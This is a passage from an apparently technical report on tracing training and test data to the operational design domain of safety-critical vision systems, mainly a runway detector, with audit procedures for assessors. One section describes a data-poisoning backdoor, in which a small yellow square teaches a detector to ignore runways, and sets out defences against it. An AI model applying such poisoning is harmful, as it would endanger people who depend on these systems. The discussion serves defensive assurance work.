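Borderline items need their own row because the measurements are imprecise. Bougacha and colleagues render each flight position in several image generators, whose positions for the same runway differ by a few metres. An aircraft near the edge of the approach cone can therefore be inside it in one generator and outside it in another. They allow small tolerances and add a category called "Extended ODD" for runways where some parameter is outside its normal range but within twice the limit.

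Items from outside the ODD are useful for testing the monitor that should reject such inputs in operation. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for runway detection that checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach cone. Testing it only on images from inside the ODD would show how often it rejects valid images, but not whether it stops invalid ones.

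Deleting an item should mean leaving it out of the next version of the dataset and archiving the original with the reason for its removal. An ODD can change, as the LARD team's did. They restricted it to clear daylight and later called the restriction obsolete. A developer who had destroyed all footage of rain and dusk before such a change would have had to collect it again. Destroying an item makes sense mainly when it is damaged beyond use or when privacy or licensing rules require it.

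### The 1,200 untraced images

In the larger invented runway example, 10,800 of the 12,000 images link to a required cell. Of the other 1,200, 700 have the tag "night", 300 combine snow with dusk, and 200 lack a tag, usually the surface condition that should have come from weather records. At ten seconds per image, one person could look at all of them in less than three and a half hours. Suppose that this review, together with a search of the flight and weather records, gives the following results:

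| Reason for having no link | What the check finds | Images | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | The camera's clock was wrong and the picture shows dusk | 40 | Correct the time and link the image |
| Night | The tag is right | 660 | Use for tests outside the ODD |
| Snow at dusk | The clock was wrong and the picture shows daylight | 45 | Correct the time and link the image |
| Snow at dusk | The tags are right | 255 | Hold back while the system's owners consider extending the ODD |
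| Missing tag | Weather or flight records place the image in a required cell | 150 | Add the tag and link the image |
| Missing tag | Weather records show snow at dusk | 20 | Hold back with the other images of snow at dusk |
| Missing tag | Nobody can recover the value | 30 | Remove |

Deleting all 1,200 images would have thrown away 235 that belong in required cells. Suppose 30 of these show distant snowy runways by day, and the cell for that condition was empty. Linking them to it raises coverage from 13 to 14 of the 15 cells, although the cell still has far fewer than the minimum of 300 images. If the developer had deleted them, it might have paid for a winter flight to replace them.

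The 275 images of snow at dusk fall outside the ODD, but excluding that condition may be a mistake if aircraft will land in it. Extending the ODD to include it would add three required cells, which at 300 images each would take 900 images. The developer has 275, so the extension makes sense only if the system needs to operate in snow at dusk.

A developer who reviews only untraced images will miss a night image wrongly tagged "dusk", because the tag has already linked it to a required condition. The review will correct errors that make the dataset look worse than it is but leave those that make it look better. It should therefore also include a random sample of linked images from each cell, with more from cells beside an ODD limit.

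### Whether removing data improves the model

Rabe proposes reducing datasets to the items required by the formal ODD and expects no loss of performance. Rabe plans to test this on several types of network, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

The proposal combines two kinds of removal. A developer can discard surplus items from well-filled cells or items from outside the ODD. Results for one kind may not apply to the other.

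Experiments support removing surplus data, though the benefit varies between datasets. In *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025), researchers removed up to 40% of nuPlan, a large driving dataset, without making the trained model worse. They selected the remaining data to keep vehicle paths as varied as possible. *A Novel Multi-layer Task-centric and Data Quality Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that detectors trained with fewer redundant views of the same objects could match or beat those trained on everything. In *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026), removing repeated labels of objects seen by several cameras improved detection on the nuScenes dataset but slightly worsened it on Argoverse 2.

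All three studies removed repetitive examples from data that suited the task. They make it plausible that Rabe can thin out a crowded cell, such as the one for near, day and dry, but they don't show what happens when a developer removes night images from the training data of a detector meant for day and dusk.

Dario and colleagues removed data for being outside the ODD. They checked the 12,212 synthetic training images in the original LARD dataset against the six parameters of the approach cone and found only 7,868, or 64%, inside it. Cappi and colleagues had judged the same dataset's completeness from plots in which the positions filled the cone. Such a plot can show that the cone contains images even when a third of the dataset's images violate one of its limits.

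Dario and colleagues trained a detector on the 7,868 images but didn't train a second one on all 12,212, so their study can't show whether the removal helped. However, according to their published rates, the detector made an error on about 22% of the test images outside the cone and 20% of those inside. If images just beyond the limits are only slightly harder than those within them, keeping the 4,344 removed images would probably have done little harm, and the added variety might have helped.

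*LARD 2.0* comes closer to a controlled comparison. Its images often show several runways, of which only some meet the ODD's limits for the aircraft's current position. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector to find only the in-ODD runways and another to find the Extended ODD runways as well. Average precision (AP), out of 100, was as follows:

| Runways that count as correct | Trained on in-ODD runways | Trained on both |
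|---|---|---|
| In-ODD only | 69.7 | 62.7 |
| In-ODD and Extended ODD | 65.0 | 69.4 |
| In-ODD, plus the Extended ODD runways that give the best score | 68.8 | 69.8 |

The seven-point advantage for removal in the first row comes mostly from the scoring, which counts the correct detection of an Extended ODD runway as a false alarm. The second detector found about 95% of those runways, compared with 57% for the first, so it lost more points. In the last row, where these detections are not counted as false alarms, the two detectors score almost equally. Whether they should count as errors depends on the system's purpose. A landing aid that must report only the runway the pilot is approaching should ignore the parallel one, while a general runway detector should find both.

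The comparison is also limited because both detectors trained on the same images and only the labels differed. It still shows that the developer needs a link for each label, not just for each image, because one image can contain a runway that belongs in the training targets and another that doesn't.

Bougacha and colleagues also tested removing whole sources. The detector trained on images from all five generators had the best average score, and leaving out any one generator did not improve that score. This was true even of the flight simulator X-Plane, although a detector trained only on X-Plane images did badly on images from the other four. Poor results from a source on its own are therefore weak grounds for removing it from a mixture. The test images were synthetic and came from the same five generators, so the comparison doesn't settle which sources help with real landings.

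Fog experiments provide the clearest evidence that training on data from outside an ODD can reduce performance within it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), training a drone detector on a mixture of clear and foggy images improved its performance in fog but reduced it under clear skies by 9.1%. The study cites a similar experiment with a detector for road scenes, in which mixed training recovered about 63% of the performance lost to fog but reduced performance in clear conditions by 8.2%. This trade-off is probably worthwhile if the ODD includes fog, but a system that switches off in fog would lose performance in clear conditions and gain little in return.

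An operational design domain rarely has a sharp boundary in practice. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that detectors trained only on clean images performed worst in fog, and their performance varied most with fog density. A system meant for clear air may encounter light haze before anyone switches it off, so including some foggy training images could be worth a small loss of performance in other conditions.

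More varied data can help a model in unfamiliar conditions without making it much worse in familiar ones. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained models to steer a simulated car. Training in several environments instead of one raised success in unfamiliar urban conditions from 60.6% to 70.1%, with only a small drop in familiar conditions. Even unrelated data can help. The ordinary photographs improved one of the railway detectors that Hao and colleagues tested, though they made another worse.

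These results don't support a general rule that developers should train only on data from inside the ODD. They do support testing each group of untraced images before removing it. For the 660 night images, the developer could train three versions of the runway detector:

- one on the traced images and the night images
- one on the traced images alone
- one on the night images and the traced images, minus a random selection of traced images equal in number to the night images

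The last two training sets are the same size, so comparing them separates the effect of removing night images from the effect of having less data. The developer should repeat each run with several random seeds and compare the results cell by cell, paying most attention to the dusk cells because dusk is most like night. If the night images make no difference, leaving them out is reasonable because it simplifies the account of what the model learned from.

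### Harmful data in valid cells

An item with correct tags and a wrong label passes in both directions. Automatic labels can also be wrong. For example, the program that projects runway corners onto LARD's images carries any error in the runway's coordinates into the labels. Bougacha and colleagues found that the coordinates in the open database they started from were usually wrong by a few metres. For the hypothetical camera used earlier, a 3-metre error moves a corner by about one pixel at 3 nautical miles and about six pixels at half a nautical mile.

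Bougacha and colleagues repaired the labels instead of deleting the images. They rendered a view from directly above the start of each runway, discarded views without clear markings, and labelled the markings in 500 images by hand. They then trained a detector to find the markings in the remaining views and used the result to calculate new runway coordinates, which corrected thousands of labels at once. They did this separately for each generator because the generators place the same runway at different coordinates.

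Where no geometry is available, developers can look for labels that conflict with the rest of the data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews several techniques. Some use statistical models to separate clean labels from suspect ones, some compare an item with its nearest neighbours, and others check whether a network gives consistent answers for two altered versions of the same image. All of them can flag data that are correct but rare. If a dataset has only one image of a distant wet runway at dusk, that image has no close neighbours and may be flagged even if its label is correct. A person should therefore review the flagged items before anyone removes them.

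Finding corrupted images requires checking the pixels. Dario and colleagues blurred, brightened and otherwise degraded LARD test images without changing the flight data, so a check against the approach cone could not detect the corruption. They then measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edge detail, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). Images failed the check if their values were extreme compared with the training set. The researchers designed the check for use in flight, but a developer could screen a dataset the same way.

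This check rejected every image with the strongest focus blur or the strongest noise. It was much less reliable for moderate "frosted" blur, where the detector made errors on 38.6% of images and the check caught only about one in six of those errors. It also rejected 19% of ordinary test images, so failing it justifies inspecting an image but not deleting it.

Malicious changes are even harder to find, because the attacker can choose items that pass the usual checks. Suppose an attacker adds a small yellow square to 48 of the 2,400 images of near, dry runways by day and deletes their runway labels. The distance, light and surface tags remain correct, so the tracing figures don't change. A network trained on these images may learn to ignore any runway with a yellow square nearby, yet behave normally on every test image without one. Security researchers call this a backdoor, a form of data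 poisoning. An attacker could also change the tags of good images so that backward tracing leads the developer to remove them.

Provenance records are the first defence. Stefani and colleagues note that EASA's objective DA-04 covers tracing the origin of the training, validation and test data. If the developer makes a cryptographic hash of each image when it arrives, they can detect later changes unless an attacker can replace the hash too. They can't use the hash to detect earlier changes, so they also need to know who supplied the data and who could edit them.

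Other checks can reveal the effects of tampering. An independent annotator who relabels a sample of images would notice missing runway labels, although a random sample of 60 from that cell has about a 30% chance of containing none of the 48. The detector's ODD requires a visible runway, so a program that searches for images without a runway label would find all 48, but a more careful attacker might shift the labels instead of deleting them. Developers can also examine the network's internal responses for a small group of images that it processes differently from the rest of the cell, or search for small patterns that change its output. None of these methods guarantees that a dataset is free of tampering.

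### Models trained on untraceable data

Many developers start with a pretrained model, whose weights come from training on a large general dataset. Dario and colleagues removed more than a third of LARD's training images because they were outside the ODD, then used the rest to adapt a pretrained YOLOv5-n detector. The standard weights for this detector come from training on COCO, which has about 118,000 training photographs of everyday scenes such as streets and kitchens. If the developer of the invented runway detector started with these weights and counted those photographs as training data, the share of images linked to a required cell would fall from 90% to about 8%.

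COCO is at least public. For some other models, nobody outside the company that trained them can list the training data, so outsiders cannot even check where the data came from.

Pretraining affects what the finished system does, even if it supplies only general visual skills, such as recognising edges and shapes, and later training uses traced data. If it had no lasting effect, developers would have no reason to use it. Mallak and Maalouf compared driving models that learned from images directly with models that used features from pretrained networks. The best comparable model without pretrained features succeeded in 57.2% of tests in unfamiliar conditions. With features from three pretrained networks, the figures were 84.0%, 86.4% and 88.5%. The researchers kept the pretrained parts fixed, so everything those parts had learned from untraced data remained in the finished system.

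The same figures are the best argument for accepting pretrained models. Refusing them would make backward tracing complete but could produce a system that performs worse in unexpected conditions. The loss may be smaller inside the ODD, since these tests measured performance outside the training conditions. Pretrained features can also slow decisions. The highest-scoring network took more than two seconds per decision, compared with about 17 milliseconds for the model without pretrained features.

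A developer can also judge a pretrained model by tests instead of its history. EASA's guidance partly takes this approach, since its data requirements for an off-the-shelf model apply to the test set. Tests with enough independent images can show that the detector works in each required cell, wherever its weights came from. But they can't rule out a backdoor, because the developer doesn't know which pattern to test for.

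A developer can reduce the remaining risk by recording the source, version and hash of the pretrained weights, choosing a model with a published training set, and comparing it with a detector trained from scratch. If the two perform equally well in the required cells, the untraceable data are unnecessary. If the pretrained detector is clearly better, the developer may have good reason to use it, but can claim backward traceability only for the data added afterwards.

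## Judging whether the links support a safety claim

Suppose the developer of the larger runway detector has closed every gap, so that each of the 15 required cells now holds at least 300 training images and 300 test images, and every image links to a cell. The developer gives the matrix to an assessor as evidence that the detector is safe in its ODD, and the assessor has to decide how well it supports that claim.

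### From a full matrix to a safe model

Getting from "every condition has data and every item has a condition" to "the model is safe in its domain" requires seven further statements to be true:

1. Each data item shows the condition that its link names.
2. The required cells include every condition that affects the model and that the system will meet.
3. The items in a cell represent the different situations within that cell.
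4. The model gives acceptable outputs on test items from every cell.
5. It does so by using features that will still be present in service.
6. The system operates only inside the ODD, or detects when it has left.
7. The remaining failure rate is low enough for the system as a whole.

The matrix alone doesn't establish any of them, because it records only that tagged items exist. An assessor can check the links by relabelling a sample of items, and can check the outputs by asking for test results for each cell instead of an average.

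Deriving the system's failure rate from the model's requires a separate calculation. Suppose the detector misses 1% of images and the landing aid fails only if the detector misses three in a row. If misses were independent, this would happen in one of every million groups of three images. But if the cause of a miss usually lasts for a whole approach, the aid could fail on nearly 1% of approaches. The number of images per cell doesn't help the assessor tell whether misses are independent.

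### Why an exercised cell is not a correct one

A software test can run faulty code without revealing the fault. Stefani and colleagues apply Jeffrey Voas's model of this problem to ODD coverage. In the model, a test reveals a fault only if it executes the faulty code, the fault makes some stored value wrong (infection), and the wrong value reaches an output that somebody can observe (propagation).

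For example, suppose a program should double a number and report whether the result is more than 8, but the programmer wrote n × n instead of 2 × n.

| Input | Correct value | Actual value | Correct output | Actual output | How far the fault gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | No | No | Execution |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | Yes | Yes | Infection |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | No | Yes | Propagation |

All three tests run the faulty line, but only the last one reveals the fault.

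Stefani and colleagues point out that covering a cell meets only the execution condition. To reveal a fault in the runway detector, an image must also contain something that the model handles badly, and the resulting error must be large enough to affect the score. Dario and colleagues accept a detection if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least 0.7 of the area they cover together. If a reflection on wet tarmac lowers this ratio from 0.9 to 0.75, the detection still passes. A training image reveals even less, because nobody treats the model's output on it as a test result.

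Stefani and colleagues suggest combining coverage with deliberate faults. A developer could train a second detector without any images of wet runways and run it on the test images for far, dusk and wet. If it passes as often as the original detector, either the wet images weren't needed in training or the test images are too easy to show that they were missing.

Even dense coverage of the inputs may leave gaps inside the network. A network converts each image into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, and computes its output from that list. Stefani and colleagues warn that quite different inputs can have nearly the same representation, while similar inputs can have very different ones. Fifteen full cells could therefore correspond to a few dense clusters of representations with untested regions between them.

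Sahu and Carlan tried to fill such regions for a network that recognises stop signs. They altered images until the test set produced every pair of internal activations that their tool tracked. The network missed 3.3% of the signs in the original test images and 98.3% in the altered ones. This shows that a test set can leave much of a network's behaviour unexamined, but it doesn't estimate failures on the road, because the altered images may look like nothing a camera would record.

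Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that the domain in which a network actually works differs fundamentally from the one people describe. They expect further refinement of the written ODD to close only a few more gaps and to create false confidence. They would rather probe the trained model to find where it works, although they are unsure how feasible this is. But an assessor still needs the written ODD, because pilots and regulators can't act on a boundary that exists only in a network's activations.

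### Conditions that nobody put in the ODD

A coverage figure can be almost perfect even when the labels omit a common hazard. In their railway study, Sahu and Carlan found that the data covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%. The weather labels included sunny, rainy and cloudy, but not fog. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the average overlap between the areas the model marked and the true ones fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. Real fog might have a larger or smaller effect, but the problem was not visible in the 99.7% figure. In their separate study of stop signs, the data lacked snow, and adding artificial snow raised the share of missed signs from 3.3% to 32.6%.

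One reply is to search for failures without using the ODD's list of conditions. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compares several such searches on 202,599 photographs of faces, using a network that failed to recognise a person in 5.6% of them. One method, Spotlight, found a group of 4,050 photographs with a failure rate of 92%, but it doesn't describe what they have in common. Another, DOMINO, put 64% of all the failures into one group and described it too vaguely to be useful. An assessor could learn from such a search that the ODD lacks a condition, but a person would have to work out which one.

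Developers can also use a language model to look for conditions they have overlooked. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, used GPT-5.5 Thinking to suggest hazards for a pedestrian detector. One suggestion was people at crosswalks, but Hüger left them out because the study's simple image measurements couldn't identify them reliably. A condition may be missing because it is hard to tag, even though somebody thought of it.

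### How practitioners choose the domain

The available data can also determine what goes into the ODD. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on safety-critical machine learning, including two academic researchers with industry experience, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The five companies in the study make cars, automated driving systems, telecommunication networks, industrial cameras and deep-learning tools. Heyn and colleagues sorted the answers into 17 challenges in six groups and discussed the themes in a workshop with 13 researchers from industry and academia.

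Six interviewees described a lack of requirements for the data's variety and criteria for its completeness. One asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Four reported a lack of guidelines for selecting training data, and three said that an unclear design domain made the data hard to specify.

One of the 17 challenges is that the design domain depends on the available data. Heyn and colleagues don't report how many interviewees raised it, so the study shows that this happens but not how often. Published projects provide examples. The LARD team, for instance, limited its design domain to clear daylight because of what its image generator could produce.

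Two later interview studies are larger. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) draws on 14 interviews at six companies about requirements for data annotation. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) draws on 16 interviews across 13 organisations about how requirements for perception systems change. Both cover the automotive industry, so they don't show whether aviation developers choose their domains the same way.

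A matrix may be full because the developer dropped the cells that were hard to fill. To check for this, the assessor should compare the ODD with the operational domain of the whole system, and ask for every earlier version of the ODD with its date and the reason for each change.

### Variation inside a cell

Two images with identical tags can differ greatly in difficulty. The 2,212 runway images that Dario and colleagues degraded kept their original flight data, so each would still link to the same cell if the cells used only those data. The detector's error rate depended heavily on the type of degradation:

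| Strongest degradation | Images with an error |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Fog | 29.3% |
| Frosted blur | 40.7% |
| Brightness | 60.5% |
| Focus blur | 61.6% |
| Noise | 81.6% |

The ODD in this study excludes fog, but it has no parameter for focus or sensor noise. A cell containing only sharp images would therefore look the same in the matrix as one that also contained blurred and noisy images.

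The best reply is to break down the test results by attributes that the cells don't include. Gannamaneni and colleagues did this for pedestrians in three public datasets, using a different network for each. They used an AI model to tag attributes such as clothing colour and searched for combinations with high error rates.

| Dataset | Average error | Error in the worst group | Group's share of pedestrians |
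|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k | 6% | 22% | 14% |
| Cityscapes | 1.5% | 10% | 9% |
| RailSem19 | 54% | 100% | 8% |

Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred among the weak groups in the first two datasets, and age mattered in RailSem19. A developer whose cells covered only weather, light and road type would have missed these weaknesses. But the search, like the ODD, is limited to the attributes someone listed, so it can't find a weakness in any other attribute.

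Wrong tags make weak groups look stronger by mixing in easier images. In the face photographs, the network failed on 69% of women wearing hats, but on only 38% of the images that the automatic tagger put in that group. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate the true rate from a manual check of about 60 images per attribute. Let E₁ be the failure rate among images tagged "wet" and E₀ the rate among those tagged "dry". If a share *a* of the "wet" tags and a share *b* of the "dry" tags are correct, the true failure rate on wet runways is:

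(b · E₁ − (1 − a) · E₀) / (a + b − 1)

With failure rates of 10% and 2%, and tags that are correct 70% and 95% of the time, the correction gives (0.095 − 0.006) / 0.65, or 13.7% instead of 10%. For the women in hats, it raised the estimate from 38% to 61%. The correction assumes that the model fails equally often on correctly and wrongly tagged images of the same condition. This may not be true, because a wet runway that the tagger mislabels may also be harder for the detector.

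### Wrong cues in a covered cell

A model can pass every test in a cell by using a feature that happens to accompany the right answer. Suppose that all the images of distant wet runways at dusk come from airports with their approach lights on. The detector may learn to detect the lights instead of the runway, in which case it will fail at an airport where the lights are off. The tags are correct and the cell is full, and test images from similar airports won't reveal the problem.

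The clearest recent demonstration is *Mask of Truth* (2025), in which Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues trained networks to recognise five conditions in chest X-rays, using a dataset of 93,203 images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Networks trained and tested on images with the whole lung area blacked out still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. For all five conditions, networks trained on complete images did better when tested with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible.

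This suggests that the networks relied heavily on cues outside the lungs. Part of the effect may come from the masks, because an image showing only lungs looks unlike anything in the training data. The test still takes little enough effort that any assessor could request it. For the runway detector, a developer could paint over the runway in an image and check whether the detector still reports one, then paint over only the lights and check whether it still finds the runway.

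Researchers can also look inside the model for wrong cues. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network on the newer LARD dataset to locate points on a runway. They split its internal representation into 512 recurring components, or "atoms", and separated those that carry content from those that carry style. They argue that an assessable model must at least keep the two apart and base its predictions largely on content. Wiegand, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, present a tool that finds components tied to misleading correlations, along with the training data behind them.

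An ordinary trace link connects an image to "dusk". SemanticLens could make backward tracing more useful by connecting a suspicious component to the images of approach lights that produced it, so the developer would know which images to balance with others. But finding no suspicious component is weak evidence that none exists, because the analysis may miss a cue or misinterpret a component.

### When the real environment differs from the ODD

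Roads and airports change after the developer writes the ODD. In June 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because their software might not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Vehicles had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that by the end of November Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

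It is unclear from the incidents alone whether Waymo's data lacked examples of closed lanes or the software mishandled a condition that the data covered. But they show how quickly a place can change. A cell for "freeway, day, dry" includes the same stretch of road before and after a crew closes a lane, unless the ODD has a parameter for closures.

Runtime monitors are the usual reply. These are checks that run during operation and reject inputs or outputs that look unsafe. Dario and colleagues combined their checks of flight position and image properties with a third monitor, which looks for unusual activity inside the detector. Together they caught about half of the images on which the detector was wrong. The following figures, calculated from the published rates, put that result in perspective:

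| Monitor | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Detector's internal activity | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Rejecting 41% of images at random would have caught 41% of the errors, so catching 48% is only a modest improvement. The monitor of internal activity performed best relative to the number of images it rejected. These figures are for ordinary test images, and the monitor of image properties does better on badly degraded ones. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

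A monitor designed for one specific failure can do much better. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes one that raises an alarm if, for example, a nearby pedestrian disappears from the system's output without leaving the monitored area. It detected 29 of 31 failures that the system itself had not signalled and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. With so few failures, the true detection rate could be as low as about 79%. In both missed cases, the network confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor had no rule against that, which shows that a list of rules can be incomplete in the same way as an ODD.

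Developers can also use feedback from operation, but they have to check that their corrections work. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 after its vehicles passed stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining on 6 November 2026 whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the new software.

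That majority doesn't prove the fix had no effect, because the later period was almost a year long and the vehicles may have met many more buses. An assessor needs the number of failures per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the fix. The developer should also be able to trace the fix from the reported incidents to a condition in the ODD, new data for that condition and new test results.

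### An audit procedure

The assessor should fix the criteria for rejection before starting and choose the samples without the developer's help.

The first step is to resample the tags. Reviewers who can't see the existing tags relabel a random sample from each cell, with larger samples where a cell barely meets its minimum. Suppose a cell has 320 test images and the reviewers find 6 wrong tags in a sample of 60. The true share of wrong tags could be as high as about 19%, which would leave only about 260 correctly tagged images. The cell then fails a minimum of 300, even though its count in the matrix meets it.

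Next, the assessor should change the cell boundaries and recompute the coverage. For example, if all the test images of distant dry runways at dusk were taken between 2 and 2.3 nautical miles away, moving the boundary between "mid" and "far" from 2 to 2.3 empties the cell. The assessor should shift every boundary by at least the measurement error and split the larger cells in half. Some counts will always fall below the minimum if the cells become small enough, so a reversed result matters only if experts consider the change that caused it unimportant.

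An assessor should then check whether failures within a cell cluster by airport, flight, camera, data source or any visible feature that the tags omit. Suppose that the detector fails on 10 of 300 images in a cell, or 3.3%, and 6 of the 10 failures are among the 30 images with standing water. The failure rate is 20% with standing water and 1.5% without it. If failures were unrelated to standing water, a cluster this large would occur about once in 10,000 times. An assessor who searches hundreds of possible groups will find some clusters by chance, so they should use new images to confirm any that matter.

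An assessor can't inspect every image, so has to choose which ones to check. Hüger ranked 1,000 street images by a risk score and selected the top 200. In 98.5% of them, the detector missed at least one pedestrian in a condition that counted as risky, compared with 34.0% of a random selection. This comparison favours the ranking by design, because 634 of the 1,000 images had a risk score of zero, so a miss in them could not count. The detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the high-risk images (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%). Some of the risk tags came from the detector's own output, so an image in which it detected nobody couldn't receive them. Assessors should take their tags from a source independent of the detector and inspect a random sample as well.

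Hüger's reporting rule is worth adopting, though. It requires every result to be accompanied by a statement of how well the data cover each risky condition. Only 2 of the 1,000 images showed night scenes, so even a perfect score would have been no evidence of safety at night.

Finally, the assessor should inspect the deletions and exclusions. This requires the archived items, the reason for each removal and the date each condition was excluded. The assessor should also run the model on a sample of the removed items. For example, if the detector failed on 12 of 400 test images in a cell (3%) and the developer then deleted 10 of the 12 as "unclear", the failure rate would fall to 2 in 390 (0.5%). The cell would still be above its minimum of 300 images, and every remaining image would have a valid link.

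Some results undermine only one cell of the matrix, which the developer can repair with better data. Others cast doubt on how the developer produced the matrix, and these are grounds for rejecting all of it.

| Check | Reject the evidence for a cell if | Reject the whole matrix if |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the tags | Too few correctly tagged items remain to meet the minimum | Wrong tags mostly fill cells that would otherwise lack data |
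| Change the boundaries | An unimportant shift leaves the cell below its minimum | Many cells depend on boundaries that the developer chose after seeing the counts |
| Look for clustered failures | A group that the system will meet in service exceeds the permitted failure rate | The developer can't provide test results for individual items |
| Inspect deletions and exclusions | The developer removed valid items without a good reason | The developer removed test items or conditions because the model failed on them |
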